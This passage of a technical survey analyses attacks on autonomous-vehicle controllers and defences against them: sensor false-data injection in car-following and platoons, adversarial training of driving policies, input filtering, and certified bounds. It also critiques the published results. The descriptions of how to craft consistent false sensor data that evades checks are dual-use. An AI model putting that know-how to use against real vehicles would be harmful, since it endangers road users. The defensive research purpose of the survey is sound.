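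### What a trusted gap reading adds

Ferdowsi and colleagues suggest a remedy themselves, which is to feed the gap error back into the speed rule:

dv/dt = λ(v̂ − v) + k × (actual gap − safe gap)

The new term slows the car when the gap is too short. If the speed estimate is too high by a constant b, the car closes in only until the two terms cancel, which happens at a gap error of λb ÷ k. With λ = 1, k = 0.1 and b = 0.5, the gap error is 5 metres.

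| Constant error in the speed estimate | Gap error after 100 seconds, speed rule alone | Final gap error with feedback, k = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 49.5 m | 5 m |
| 1.0 m/s | 99 m | 10 m |
| 1.5 m/s | 148.5 m | 15 m |

With these settings the car does not overshoot. If it starts at the safe gap behind a leader at constant speed, estimation errors of up to 0.5 metres per second cannot push the gap error beyond 5 metres, whatever their pattern. Raising k to 0.25 lowers this limit to 2 metres, but above that value the car begins to overshoot. So adding one term to the formula limits the damage more reliably than the learned weights do.

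The limit holds only if the gap reading is true. If the attacker makes the gap look 10 metres longer than it is, the car follows 10 metres closer, and a larger k does not help. Training cannremove this dependence on some true reading. Suppose the leader drives at 25 metres per second, and the attacker alters every speed and gap reading to match a leader at 25.5. The car receives the same data as it would behind a real leader at that speed, so any policy must act the same way in both cases, and the car eventually hits the slower leader. To prevent this, at least one relevant channel must be out of the attacker's reach, and the car must be able to identify it.

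The channel that qualifies depends on the vehicle. Komissarov's radar attack, described in the previous section, falsified distance and speed together, so a gap reading from the same radar would not qualify, but one from a separate camera or lidar might.

### The claims about equilibrium

A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only its own. Ferdowsi and colleagues state that their game must have one because it is zero-sum, though the equilibrium may require the players to randomise. They also state that their algorithm converges to it.

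A zero-sum game may have no equilibrium. For example, if two players each name a number and the larger number wins, either player could always have named a larger one. The standard existence theorems require limits on the available actions, and players must be able to reach those limits. In the car-following game, the weights have no limits except their sum, and an injection can approach its cap but not reach it.

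An equilibrium does exist if injections may equal their caps and sensor noise is ignored. The car puts all its weight on the camera, the sensor with the smallest cap, and the attacker adds 0.5 metres per second to every reading, always in the same direction. The car cannot do better because every set of weights gives the same error, and neither can the attacker, because the car uses only the camera and the injection there is already at its cap. In this equilibrium the gap error grows steadily and never levels off, so the play that Ferdowsi and colleagues observed had not reached it.

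The example also shows that when every channel can be attacked, the car should give the most weight to the sensor whose readings are hardest to falsify, even if another sensor is less noisy.

Ferdowsi and colleagues cite work on self-play by Heinrich and Silver (2016) to support convergence and give no proof of their own. The usual convergence proofs for Q-learning assume that the environment follows fixed rules. Here each player's environment includes another player who is still learning, so an action that worked earlier may now fail. Heinrich and Silver dealt with this partly by training an additional network to imitate each player's average past behaviour, which the car-following algorithm does not do. The same difficulty arises when an adversary trains against a complete driving policy.

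### Choosing sensors with a bandit algorithm

Later in 2018, *Cyber-Physical Security and Safety of Autonomous Connected Vehicles* (Ferdowsi, Ali and colleagues) replaced the speed rule with a controller that does use the gap. Its target gap is v² ÷ 2b, the distance the car needs to stop when braking at rate b. For a car travelling at 20 metres per second, with b = 2.5 metres per second squared, the target gap is 80 metres.

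The car can predict its own speed and the gap from one moment to the next, so it ignores any reading that differs too much from the prediction. A threshold of three standard deviations keeps 99.7 per cent of good readings, but at ten readings a second, the car would still discard a good reading from each sensor about twice a minute. A lower threshold would catch smaller attacks but discard more good readings.

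The leader's speed is harder to predict, because the follower does not know what the leader will do next. The car therefore checks those readings afterwards, against the gap:

leader's speed ≈ own speed + (change in gap ÷ elapsed time)

This check would expose the steady push described above. If the car travels at 25.5 metres per second and the gap shrinks by half a metre in a second, the leader's speed is 25 metres per second, whatever the beacon reports. The check becomes more precise when the gap is measured over a longer interval. If each gap reading is accurate to 10 centimetres, the calculated speed has a typical error of 1.4 metres per second over a tenth of a second and 0.14 over a full second.

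Ferdowsi and colleagues treat the choice of which sensors to use as a *multi-armed bandit*, a problem in which someone repeatedly picks from several options and learns how good each is only by trying it. Here the options are the 15 combinations of four sensors. After each choice, the car scores the combination by how far its readings disagree with the gap-based speed, relative to normal noise. It then favours combinations with good average scores, adding a bonus for those it has rarely tried. This method is far simpler than a pair of LSTM networks, and there is a theoretical limit on how fast its mistakes accumulate.

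That theory assumes the average quality of each option stays the same, but an attacker can break this assumption by waiting before attacking. Suppose a combination has averaged a normal score of 1 over 1,000 choices, and an attack then raises its score to 5. The average reaches 2 only after another 333 choices, or 33 seconds if the car picks that combination every time. The simulations confirmed that larger injections show up sooner.

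Ferdowsi and colleagues report that the algorithm detected attacks on the leader's speed in under four seconds, however many sensors were affected. They consider this fast enough because the car travels 80 metres in four seconds, which equals the safe gap. But the car needs that gap for braking. If the leader stopped instantly and the car did nothing for four seconds, the car would use up the whole gap and hit the leader at 72 km/h. To avoid that, it would have to brake in response to the gap reading before it had identified the attack.

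In the final comparison, the attacker raised the readings of one sensor of each type by 50 per cent. The gap error accumulated steadily with a Kalman filter alone and stayed close to zero with the full defence. The attack was large and left three of the four sensors of each type unaltered. A harder case would be an attack that produced false but consistent values for both the gap and the leader's speed. The car predicts the gap partly from the leader's estimated speed and checks that speed against the gap, so two false values that agree could pass both tests.

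In *Deep reinforcement learning approach for autonomous vehicle systems*, Rasheed, Hu and Zhang (2020) also addressed attacks on sensors and communication links. They combined reinforcement learning with an LSTM-based generative adversarial network, in which one network produces artificial data and another learns to tell it apart from real data.

### Platoons under false data

A *platoon* is a line of vehicles that follow one another closely and exchange their speeds and accelerations by radio. These messages let a follower respond before the gap has changed, so the vehicles can drive closer together, but an attacker can also exploit the messages.

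Vyas and Dey (2025), in *Secure Control of Connected and Autonomous Electrified Vehicles Under Adversarial Cyber-Attacks*, used PPO to train a defender for an electric car that follows a platoon leader. The attacker falsifies the leader's reported acceleration and the car's own battery current reading. The car's ordinary controller already uses the gap, which limits the damage but not enough. The controller's gain on the gap error is 0.7, so if we leave the battery out of the calculation, a false acceleration of 10 metres per second squared shifts the final gap by 10 ÷ 0.7, or about 14 metres. The intended gap at standstill is only 5 metres.

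The learned defender adds a correction of up to 10 metres per second squared in either direction. In simulation it kept the gap safe against false accelerations of up to 15 metres per second squared and, in separate tests, false currents of up to 40 amperes. These attacks are large, and a simple limit on plausible acceleration would reject many of them.

The defender's main input is the difference between the car's measured motion and the motion expected from a stored model of the leader. Vyas and Dey assume the car's own measurements of gap, speed and acceleration are true, and the model correctly supplies the leader's speed and acceleration without any message. In traffic, a leader that braked for a pedestrian would deviate from the model, and the defender would have to tell this apart from an attack.

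Huisman, Murguia and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Healing Hybrid Control as a Proxy for Detection and Mitigation*, avoid such a model by using voting instead of learning. They rewrite one platoon controller in two forms that use different data but produce the same command. Both forms use the gap and the car's own speed, but one adds the leader's measured acceleration and the other adds the leader's commanded acceleration. Running each form on two copies of its message gives four commands, which agree when all the data are true. If one message is false, one command differs from the other three, and the car ignores that command.

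The gap and the car's own speed need three independent sensors each, so the whole scheme takes ten signals. It tolerates one false gap reading, one false reading of the car's own speed and one false message at the same time, even if the attacker switches from one message to another without warning. In a simulation with five successive attacks in ten seconds, the chosen command was always the same as it would have been without an attack. Huisman and colleagues also prove that every equivalent form of their controller needs a true measurement of the gap, although the car can replace some messages from the leader.

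The simulation had no sensor noise. With noise, the four commands would never agree exactly, and Huisman and colleagues warn that the controller might then switch back and forth rapidly and become unstable. The messages also all come from the leader's transmitter, so an attacker who controlled it could falsify them together, and the vote would no longer help.

Another approach is to estimate the false data and subtract them. Eslami and Yu (2026), in *Resilient Control of Switched Vehicle Platoons under False Data Injection Attacks*, give each vehicle an estimator for every radio link. They prove that the platoon's errors eventually stay within a fixed bound as long as the false signal changes at a limited rate, even if it grows without limit. The proof therefore covers attacks that build up slowly, but not sudden jumps. The 2018 game used almost the opposite assumption, capping the size of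 an injection but letting it jump at every step.

In a long platoon, an error in one vehicle can also grow as it passes down the line. If each vehicle amplifies a speed change by 10 per cent, the change is 2.6 times as large after ten vehicles. A platoon that does not amplify disturbances this way is *string stable*. *Residual Learning-Based Control of Vehicle Platoons with ℓ2 Stability Guarantees* (2026) adds a learned correction to a conventional controller and limits how strongly the correction can amplify its input, which yields conditions for string stability. *DCT-MARL* (Xu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) trains the vehicles of a platoon together to cope with late and missing messages. Both papers address disturbances rather than false data, and a platoon that handles missing messages well may still act on false ones.

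The most detailed recent test used a single car with adaptive cruise control in simulated traffic on a circular road. *TRACER* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calculates how strongly a normal controller would respond to small changes in the gap, the relative speed and the car's own speed. If any of the three calculated values leaves the range found in attack-free driving, a policy trained to imitate normal driving takes over. This switch occurred in all 60 test episodes, ten for each of six scripted attacks. It took less than a tenth of a second for five of the attacks. When the attacker froze the car's own speed reading, it took 8.7 seconds on average, because a frozen reading is almost correct at first in steady traffic.

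After the switch, the average gap error was between 0.21 and 0.41 metres, depending on the attack. However, Yang and colleagues compute the recovered gap from the leader's true speed, and several of their attacks replace the information about the leader, so a car on the road would need another source for that speed. The trigger results cover only episodes with an attack, so they do not show how often normal driving in unfamiliar traffic would set off the trigger.

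## Training a driving policy against an adversary

The car-following learner in the previous section chose only how much to trust each sensor. *Adversarial training* trains the whole driving policy against a second network, the *adversary*, which disturbs the vehicle or falsifies its observations in the simulator. The policy learns to drive despite this interference, and after training only the policy is installed in the vehicle.

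The designer decides what the adversary may change and what it is rewarded for. Poor choices can make the driving policy worse than one trained without an adversary.

### The training loop

Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, trained the two networks in turns, and many later methods do the same:

1. Give both networks their starting weights.
2. Hold the adversary fixed. Run the policy in the simulator while the adversary interferes, and update the policy so that it earns more reward.
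3. Hold the policy fixed. Run the two together again, and update the adversary so that it earns more of its own reward.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until neither network improves much.
5. Train a new adversary against the finished policy and measure the damage.

Training the networks in turns gives each one an unchanging opponent for a while. This reduces but does not eliminate the problem described in the previous section, where each player's environment changes because the other is still learning. Using one fixed adversary throughout would be simpler, but Pinto and colleagues warn that the policy could then learn to cope only with that adversary.

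The adversary's strength also has to be limited, because very large forces make learning unstable. In the extreme case, the policy never succeeds at its task and has nothing to learn from. *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training* (2022) describes one remedy, restraining the adversary so that training gradually becomes harder.

### Pushing the vehicle

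The methods in this part and the next two differ in what the adversary controls. Most date from 2017 to 2020, and current methods build on them.

Pinto and colleagues let it apply forces. A simulator never matches the real machine exactly, and they treat the mismatch as an extra force. More friction than expected, for example, acts like a push against the direction of travel. A policy that withstands the worst pushes should therefore also cope with a heavier body or a different surface. The policy receives a reward r at each step and the adversary receives −r, which gives the objective

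max over policies [ min over adversaries ( expected sum of r ) ]

They tested this on simulated robots that balance a pole, walk, hop or swim, and trained 50 policies for each task. With no disturbance, the best adversarially trained policy scored 7 to 8 per cent higher than the best ordinary one on two tasks, about 1 per cent lower on two others, and the same on the easy pole task. The adversarially trained policies also held up better when the team changed the robots' mass or the friction.

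The pole task shows why a learned adversary can find weaknesses that a designer would miss. When the cart was moving fast with the pole upright, the adversary pushed the pole in the direction of travel. The cart had to speed up further, which could take it out of bounds. Pushing the other way would have done less harm, because the cart could have slowed down.

Ma, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, applied the idea to a simulated car that keeps or changes lanes on an empty three-lane road. The adversary could alter the car's acceleration and steering by up to 20 per cent of their maximum values (0.6 metres per second squared and 4 degrees). In the zero-sum game, the adversary almost always did best by disturbing the car as much as possible. Some driving policies became too cautious,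 some never recovered from early failures, and some learned to handle only the largest disturbances.

Ma and colleagues therefore tried a *semi-competitive* game:

adversary's reward = −(driving reward) + 3 for each disturbance below its limit

With two disturbances, the bonus can reach 6 per step. It was meant to make the adversary attack weakly at first and more strongly only as the policy improved.

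The published rewards suggest that the bonus also changed the adversary's goal. The driving reward never exceeds 3.5 per step, so an adversary that stays below both limits earns at least 2.5 per step. Forcing the car off the road earns it 11, including the bonus, but ends a run that could last 200 steps. If at least five steps remain, the adversary earns more by keeping the car on the road and making it drive badly. In the zero-sum version, a crash earns the adversary 5 and stops the car from earning more reward, so the adversary benefits from causing one. The gentler adversary may be better to train against, but it is a less realistic attacker.

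One combination worked well. It used the semi-competitive reward and trained each player against the other's average past behaviour, as in Heinrich and Silver's approach (see the previous section). The resulting policy had no failures under heavy-tailed random disturbances or against a newly trained adversary. When the steering responded more slowly or the distance between the axles changed, it was also safer than the policy from ordinary training and drove only slightly less efficiently. But most of the other robust policies were both less safe and less efficient than the ordinary one. All tests were in simulation with no other cars, so "collision" meant leaving the road.

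An adversary can also control other road users, which is useful for testing as well as training. In *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning Framework for Benchmarking Collision Avoidance Mechanisms in Autonomous Vehicles*, Behzadan and Munir (2019) used deep reinforcement learning to examine how collision-avoidance systems behave in the worst case.

### Changing the chosen action

An attacker who reaches the actuators can make the vehicle do something other than what the policy chose. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, describe two forms of this. If a is the policy's action and ā is the adversary's, the vehicle carries out either

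- a with probability 1 − α and ā with probability α (a takeover), or
- (1 − α)a + αā (a blend).

In both cases the policy maximises the return that remains after the adversary has done its worst. Setting α to zero gives ordinary training.

The I-24 controller from the first section can choose accelerations from −3 to 1.5 metres per second squared. If α is 0.1 and the policy brakes fully while the adversary accelerates fully, the blend gives 0.9 × (−3) + 0.1 × 1.5 = −2.55. The car therefore always loses 15 per cent of its braking, much as it would under a steady force or when overloaded. The takeover gives full braking nine times in ten and full acceleration the tenth time, which is more like a sudden shove. The average acceleration is the same in both cases.

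For takeovers, Tessler and colleagues prove that there is an optimal policy that never randomises, and that their basic algorithm converges to the equilibrium. The convergence guarantee requires the algorithm to solve each stage exactly, which a neural network does only approximately. For blends, the best policy may have to choose its actions partly at random.

In tests on simulated robots, the method produced policies that withstood abrupt disturbances and changes in mass. The researchers were surprised that it also improved performance when there were no disturbances. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Adversarial Perturbations in Action Space* (2024) keeps the zero-sum objective and examines how perturbation size affects performance.

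### Changing what the policy observes

False sensor data leave the vehicle where it is and change only the policy's information. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, call this setting a *state-adversarial Markov decision process*. A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning, in which the next state depends only on the present state and action. In the adversarial version, the adversary replaces the true state s with a false one, ν(s), within a permitted range. The policy acts on ν(s), but the vehicle moves on from s:

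max over policies [ min over ν ( expected discounted return when the policy sees ν(s) ) ], with |ν(s) − s| ≤ ε for every input

Suppose the adversary can make each of two situations look like the other, and the two call for different actions. A policy that picks the right action for the reported situation is then always wrong, while one that chooses at random is sometimes right. Zhang and colleagues also prove that there may be no policy that is best in every state, because doing better in one state can mean doing worse in another.

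They then ask how much an attack can cost. The answer depends on how far a false observation can shift the policy's choice of action. They measure the shift by the total variation distance D, which is 0 if the two sets of action probabilities are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. If D is the largest shift that any permitted false observation can cause, then

loss of return ≤ 2 × [1 + γ ÷ (1 − γ)²] × (largest reward in one step) × D

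With a discount factor γ of 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, the constant is about 19,800. The best and worst possible returns differ by only 200, so the formula is uninformative unless D is below about 0.01. It gives a reason to keep D small but does not guarantee safety. The next section covers tighter proofs.

Training keeps D small with a *smoothness penalty*. At each state the policy visits, an algorithm searches for the permitted false observation that would change the action most. For a policy that outputs an average acceleration μ and adds random variation with standard deviation σ, the penalty at that state is

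½ × (μ under the worst false observation − μ under the true one)² ÷ σ²

If the car brakes at 1.0 metre per second squared on true data and 0.4 on the worst false data, and σ is 0.3, the penalty is ½ × 0.6² ÷ 0.3² = 2. The adversary here is a new search at each state, rather than a second network that learns from experience, so it cannot plan ahead.

The results for PPO on three simulated robots show how much the method of training matters. All scores are average rewards.

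| Robot | Training | No attack | Random noise | Strongest attack tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Ordinary PPO | 3,168 | 2,915 | 734 |
| Hopper | Attacked in half of training steps | 174 | 141 | 42 |
| Hopper | Smoothness penalty | 3,523 | 3,080 | 1,403 |
| Walker | Ordinary PPO | 4,620 | 4,480 | 914 |
| Walker | Attacked in half of training steps | −11 | −11 | −12 |
| Walker | Smoothness penalty | 4,912 | 4,895 | 2,468 |
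| Humanoid | Ordinary PPO | 5,271 | 5,648 | 884 |
| Humanoid | Attacked in half of training steps | 234 | 240 | 98 |
| Humanoid | Smoothness penalty | 6,624 | 6,614 | 6,074 |

Zhang and colleagues found that training PPO on attacked observations ruined the policy, even when it was tested without an attack. The ordinary hopper lost only 8 per cent of its reward under random noise, but 77 per cent under the strongest attack. The penalty protected the humanoid almost completely, but the hopper still lost 60 per cent of its reward. Zhang and colleagues also tested policies on video games, but not on driving. *Robust Lane Change Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles* was an early paper to apply an observation adversary to driving.

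### Why lowering the reward can be the wrong goal

A zero-sum adversary does whatever lowers the driving reward most, which may not be a crash. Two recent driving studies, described below, use this reward:

driving reward = speed ÷ 15 metres per second − 1 if there is a collision

At 13 metres per second, a car earns a reward of about 0.87 per step, or 26 over 30 steps. An adversary that keeps the car at a standstill throughout takes away all 26. One that causes a crash halfway takes away 14, made up of 1 for the collision and 13 for the rest of the run, assuming the crash ends the run. The zero-sum adversary therefore gains more from the standstill. If the run continued after a crash, the adversary would gain as much by slowing the car by half a metre per second for 30 steps as by crashing it.

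A policy trained against such an adversary may learn to keep moving under attack but get little practice at avoiding crashes. In a *general-sum* game, the adversary has a separate reward of 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, while the policy still earns reward for speed and loses it for collisions.

*Trustworthy autonomous driving via defense-aware robust reinforcement learning against worst-case observational perturbations* (He, Huang and Lv, 2024) predates the recent general-sum methods and also trains a driving policy against an attacker that tries to cause safety violations such as collisions. In this method, which later papers call DARRL, the policy maximises its return while limiting its expected safety cost and how far the attacker can change its actions. He, Huang and Lv tested it on a highway, an on-ramp and an intersection.

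The DARRL attacker picks the most harmful false observation for the present moment, without planning ahead, so it could miss a series of small errors that add up to a crash.

### An adversary that plans ahead

Fan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles*, gave the adversary the ability to plan. Their method is called intelligent general-sum constrained adversarial reinforcement learning (IGCARL). They tested it in SUMO, an open-source traffic simulator, on an *unprotected left turn*, in which a car crosses oncoming traffic that no signal has stopped.

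The policy observes the car's speed and heading, and the distance, direction and velocity of the nearest vehicle in each of six directions. It outputs an acceleration between −7.6 and 7.6 metres per second squared. A run lasts at most 30 steps and succeeds if the car reaches the target lane without a collision.

The adversary receives the true observation and works in two stages. First, a network trained with SAC picks a target acceleration for the car. A search then looks for a false observation, within ε of the true one, that brings the policy's output as close to that target as possible. Because the network learns from collisions over whole runs, it can pick an acceleration that does no harm at first but leads to a crash several steps later. The search needs the policy's weights, so this is a white-box attack.

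Training places two constraints on the driving policy. The *collision-risk constraint* uses the adversary's value estimates, which reflect what it has learned about which accelerations tend to lead to collisions. When the policy's observations are true, it must choose actions that score low on these estimates. This is meant to stop it from carrying odd behaviour learned under attack into normal traffic. The *policy-consistency constraint* limits the average squared difference between the policy's actions on true and false data to 0.01. If the network's output runs from −1 to 1, this corresponds to a typical change in acceleration of 0.76 metres per second squared.

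Both constraints enter training as penalties with adjustable weights. Each weight rises while the policy violates its constraint and falls once the policy satisfies it, so the designer has to set only the limits by hand.

The table gives the percentage of successful turns. SAC-Lag is SAC with a safety constraint but no adversary.

| ε | SAC | SAC-Lag | DARRL | IGCARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 100 | 100 | 98.50 | 100 |
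| 0.01 | 99.20 | 98.50 | 97.40 | 96.00 |
| 0.03 | 35.38 | 16.75 | 57.25 | 74.50 |
| 0.05 | 6.50 | 4.83 | 68.17 | 87.17 |

The gain at 0.05 is 19 percentage points, from 68.17 to 87.17 per cent, which Fan and colleagues report as a relative gain of 27.9 per cent. By contrast, the ordinary SAC policy went from a perfect record to failing more than nine times in ten. At 0.01, however, plain SAC did better than IGCARL, so the defence brought no benefit against the smallest errors.

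Fan and colleagues also tested how much a one-step change shifts each policy's action. TD3, an algorithm similar to SAC but with a deterministic policy, appeared to be the most stable baseline, yet it completed only about 5 per cent of turns under the planned attack at 0.05. A policy can respond smoothly to each small error and still crash after a series of them, which limits what a smoothness penalty can achieve alone.

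It is unclear how much of the gain comes from the general-sum reward, because DARRL's attacker already aims at collisions and the two methods also differ in planning and constraints. The comparison did not include a version of IGCARL with a zero-sum adversary, which would have isolated the effect.

### Attacks at a few critical moments

In *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense*, Wei, Fan and colleagues (2026) argue that danger on the road is concentrated in a few moments, and that a policy under constant attack in training sees too little normal driving. Their method, criticality-aware robust reinforcement learning (CARRL), therefore limits the adversary to false observations in at most 5 of the 30 steps. Four of the six authors also worked on IGCARL.

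At each step, the adversary sees the true observation, the action the policy would take and the number of attacks it has left. It chooses whether to attack and which acceleration to aim for. Its reward again comes only from collisions. When it does not attack, its choice of acceleration has no effect on the car, so training ignores that choice for the step.

Attacked steps make up at most a sixth of the driving policy's experience, so Wei and colleagues store attacked and normal steps separately and draw half of each training batch from each store. They also limit how far an attack may change the policy's action probabilities. They apply this limit only to attacked steps, because the difference on normal steps is zero and including them in the average would understate the effect of attacks.

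The tests used the same type of left turn and similar baselines. The table shows success rates in per cent, with average speed in the last row.

| ε | PPO | SAC-Lag | DARRL | CARRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 100 | 96.33 | 81.67 | 100 |
| 0.03 | 17.83 | 68.00 | 48.17 | 96.33 |
| 0.05 | 12.67 | 48.17 | 42.17 | 95.60 |
| 0.07 | 10.00 | 38.67 | 34.83 | 61.33 |
| Speed without attack (m/s) | 12.97 | 12.68 | 12.73 | 10.98 |

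At a bound of 0.05, CARRL beat the best baseline, SAC-Lag, by more than 47 percentage points. It also led by at least 26.5 points in lighter traffic and stayed above 50 per cent in heavier traffic at the largest bound. Five false observations made PPO fail seven times in eight, which supports the claim that timing matters.

The protection drops sharply when the bound exceeds 0.05. With the scaling from the second section's example, raising the bound to 0.07 increases the permitted errors from 10 to 14 metres and from 0.75 to 1.05 metres per second. Collisions rise from about one turn in 23 to more than one in three. A designer who slightly underestimates the attacker could therefore lose much of the protection.

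Wei and colleagues also tested CARRL under attack at every step and compared it with a version trained under nonstop attack. CARRL had 26.83 per cent fewer collisions but completed 6.5 per cent fewer turns. If both figures are percentage points, as the paper's other comparisons are, the share of runs with neither a crash nor a completed turn was 33 points higher for CARRL. In those runs, the car probably waited or crept along until time ran out. The adversary got no reward for causing such runs, so training did little to discourage them.

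### What the numbers can support

IGCARL succeeded in 74.5 per cent of turns at ε = 0.03 and 87.17 per cent at 0.05. Against the strongest possible attacker, the same policy cannot succeed more often at 0.05 than at 0.03, because an attacker who may change each input by up to 0.05 can also use any attack allowed at 0.03.

IGCARL's success rate rises from 74.5 per cent at an attack bound of 0.03 to 87.17 per cent at 0.05, even though the larger bound allows every attack that the smaller one does. If both figures come from the same trained policies, the true success rate at 0.05 is at most 74.5 per cent, and the adversary at 0.05 missed the more effective attack found at 0.03. If Fan and colleagues trained separate policies for each bound, the policy trained at 0.05 should succeed at least 87.17 per cent of the time at 0.03 against an equally capable attacker, and would be the better choice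 there too. Either way, 87.17 per cent is the success rate against one learned adversary, not the worst case. DARRL's success rate also rises, from 57.25 to 68.17 per cent, which suggests that the increase comes from the attack rather than from anything specific to IGCARL.

The formula for the false observation is a possible cause. As printed, it makes each step of the search move the policy's action away from the adversary's target instead of towards it. Wei and colleagues print the opposite sign in the later paper, so this may be a misprint. But if the code contained the same error, the attack would have been weaker than intended.

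The decimals in the published success rates suggest that the rows do not average the same set of policies. Fan and colleagues evaluate each policy on 200 runs, so an average over five trained policies must be a multiple of 0.1 percentage points, over four a multiple of 0.125, and over three a multiple of about 0.167. The published rates fit five policies without attack and at an attack bound of 0.01, four at 0.03, and three at 0.05. This would not explain IGCARL's rise, because the reported spread between its policies is below 2 points at both of the larger bounds.

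The CARRL figures have a similar problem. Wei and colleagues describe testing five trained policies with 500 runs each, which can produce only percentages that are multiples of 0.04. CARRL's 95.60 fits this, but SAC-Lag's 48.17 does not. That figure and nearly all the others fit three policies with 200 runs each, so the headline comparison may combine tests of different sizes. At 0.07, SAC-Lag has 38.67 per cent successes and 61.33 per cent collisions, while CARRL has exactly the reverse, with the same reported spread. This could be a coincidence or a copying error, and someone should check it against the original runs before relying on the 61.33.

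DARRL is the most informative baseline because it appears in both papers. Without an attack, it succeeds in 98.5 per cent of turns in the earlier paper and 81.67 per cent in the later one, a difference that must come from the training or the simulated traffic. Under attack at 0.05, it succeeds in 68.17 per cent of turns in the earlier paper, where the adversary may attack at every step, but in only 42.17 per cent in the later one, where it may attack five times. The unlimited attack should do at least as much damage, since an adversary free to attack at every step could choose the same five. Part of the gap arises because the later DARRL drove worse even without an attack, but its success rate also fell further under attack, by 39.5 percentage points compared with 30.3 for the earlier one.

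The main finding holds despite these anomalies. A lead of 47 points is far larger than any effect of rounding or test size, and ordinary policies collapsed under attack in both papers. But the exact margins are unreliable, and we cannot conclude that CARRL, at 95.6 per cent, is better than IGCARL, at 87.17 per cent, because the attacks had different limits and Wei and colleagues did not include IGCARL among their baselines. The section on testing discusses how to build an attack strong enough to settle such questions.

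### The price in normal driving

Vehicles are not under attack most of the time, so any loss in normal driving affects almost every journey. Without an attack, CARRL is about 15 per cent slower than PPO. At these average speeds, that adds 0.7 seconds over 50 metres, a small delay at one dangerous junction but a considerable one if the policy drives this way everywhere.

CARRL's lower speed, rather than resistance to false data, may also explain some of its success under attack. Braking at 7.6 metres per second squared, a car needs 7.9 metres to stop from CARRL's average speed and 11.1 metres from PPO's. Capping the baselines at CARRL's average speed and attacking them again would test this explanation. If they then did nearly as well as CARRL, a speed limit would be a much simpler defence.

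IGCARL gives up less performance in normal driving. Its average speed without an attack was 12.57 metres per second, about 4 per cent slower than the fastest method, SAC-Lag, at 13.12. Fan and colleagues report the difference as 2.5 per cent in the text, but that figure matches IGCARL's speed under attack at 0.05, not its speed in normal driving.

The earlier work shows that making a policy more robust does not always worsen its normal performance. Tessler and colleagues saw better performance even without disturbances, and the smoothness penalty raised the humanoid's normal score by a quarter, possibly because both methods discourage a policy from relying on fine details of the simulator. But simulated robots don't have to find and use gaps in oncoming traffic, as a car does, so caution reduces their performance less.

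### Filtering the inputs instead of retraining

Some defences leave the policy unchanged and clean its observations. In *Advancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning with an Ensemble Defense Approach*, Mohan, Rößle and colleagues (2025) place three filters in front of an ordinary Q-learning policy. The first adds a little random noise to try to break up the attacker's pattern. The second is an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce normal observations, which tends to make a false observation more typical. The third uses principal component analysis to keep only the main patterns in the data. The policy receives the average of the three outputs.

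The team tested this in a simple highway simulator, with 100 runs for each condition. The policy could change lanes, speed up, slow down or do nothing.

| Condition | Collision rate, highway | Collision rate, merging |
|---|---|---|
| No attack, no filter | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Attack, no filter | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Attack, best single filter | 0.24 | 0.39 |
| Attack, all three filters | 0.09 | 0.02 |

The combination did much better than any one filter, and it needs no retraining, which makes it attractive for a policy already in use. On the highway, though, the filtered policy still crashed three times as often as the unfiltered policy did without an attack, and it recovered only 60 per cent of the normal reward.

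The attack was a weak test. It changed every input in a single step, in the direction that most disturbed the undefended policy, without accounting for the filters. In an *adaptive attack*, an attacker who knows the defence would search for false observations that still mislead the policy after filtering. Such an attacker could exploit the noise filter, which passes the error through almost unchanged. Since the policy receives the average of three outputs, about a third of the error gets through even if the other two filters remove all of it. An attacker allowed to make changes three times as large could then restore the original error.

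Mohan and colleagues plan to try stronger attacks, including ones that take several steps to find each false observation. A planning adversary like IGCARL's would be a further test, because it can wait for a moment when even a small remaining error is dangerous. The filters also need testing without an attack, because an autoencoder trained on normal traffic may rebuild a rare but real event, such as a car stopped across the lane, as something more ordinary. The published results do not show how often that happens.

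## Proving how much a bounded attack can change

The success rates in the previous section depend on the attacks that researchers tried, and a better attacker might do more damage. A *certified bound* is a proved limit on how much any attack can change an action or a return, provided its perturbations stay within a stated size. Researchers can obtain one by calculating every output a network could produce for a range of inputs, or by adding random noise to the observations and deriving the limit statistically.

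### Passing bounds through the network

*Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Everett, Lütjens and How, 2020) presents a method for choosing actions when an attacker may have altered the policy's inputs. If the attacker can change an input by at most ε, the true input lies within ε of the one the policy receives. The method passes this range through a trained Q-network to calculate a guaranteed minimum value for each action, then picks the action with the highest minimum. The network does not have to be retrained, and ε can differ between inputs.

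Suppose a car reads a gap of 30 metres and ε is 5 metres, so the true gap is between 25 and 35. An invented network has two hidden units and two actions:

h₁ = max(0, 32 − gap)

h₂ = max(0, gap − 20)

value of holding speed = h₂ − 2h₁

value of braking = 8 − 0.4h₁ − 0.2h₂

At 30 metres, h₁ is 2 and h₂ is 10. This gives holding speed a value of 6 and braking a value of 5.2, so an ordinary policy holds its speed.

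*Interval bounds* treat each unit separately. Over the whole range, h₁ lies between 0 and 7 and h₂ between 5 and 15. Holding speed could be worth as little as 5 − 14 = −9, and braking as little as 8 − 2.8 − 3 = 2.2, so the robust policy brakes.

The bound of 2.2 is too pessimistic because it combines the value of h₁ at a gap of 25 metres with the value of h₂ at 35, and the gap cannot be both. *Linear bounds*, which Everett and colleagues use, keep track of how each unit depends on the input. Here h₂ equals gap − 20 throughout the range, and h₁ never rises above the straight line 0.7 × (35 − gap). Substituting both shows that braking is worth at least 2.2 + 0.08 × gap, which is never below 4.2 in this range.

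| Action | Value at the reported gap | Interval bound | Linear bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold speed | 6 | −9 | −9 |
| Brake | 5.2 | 2.2 | 4.2 |

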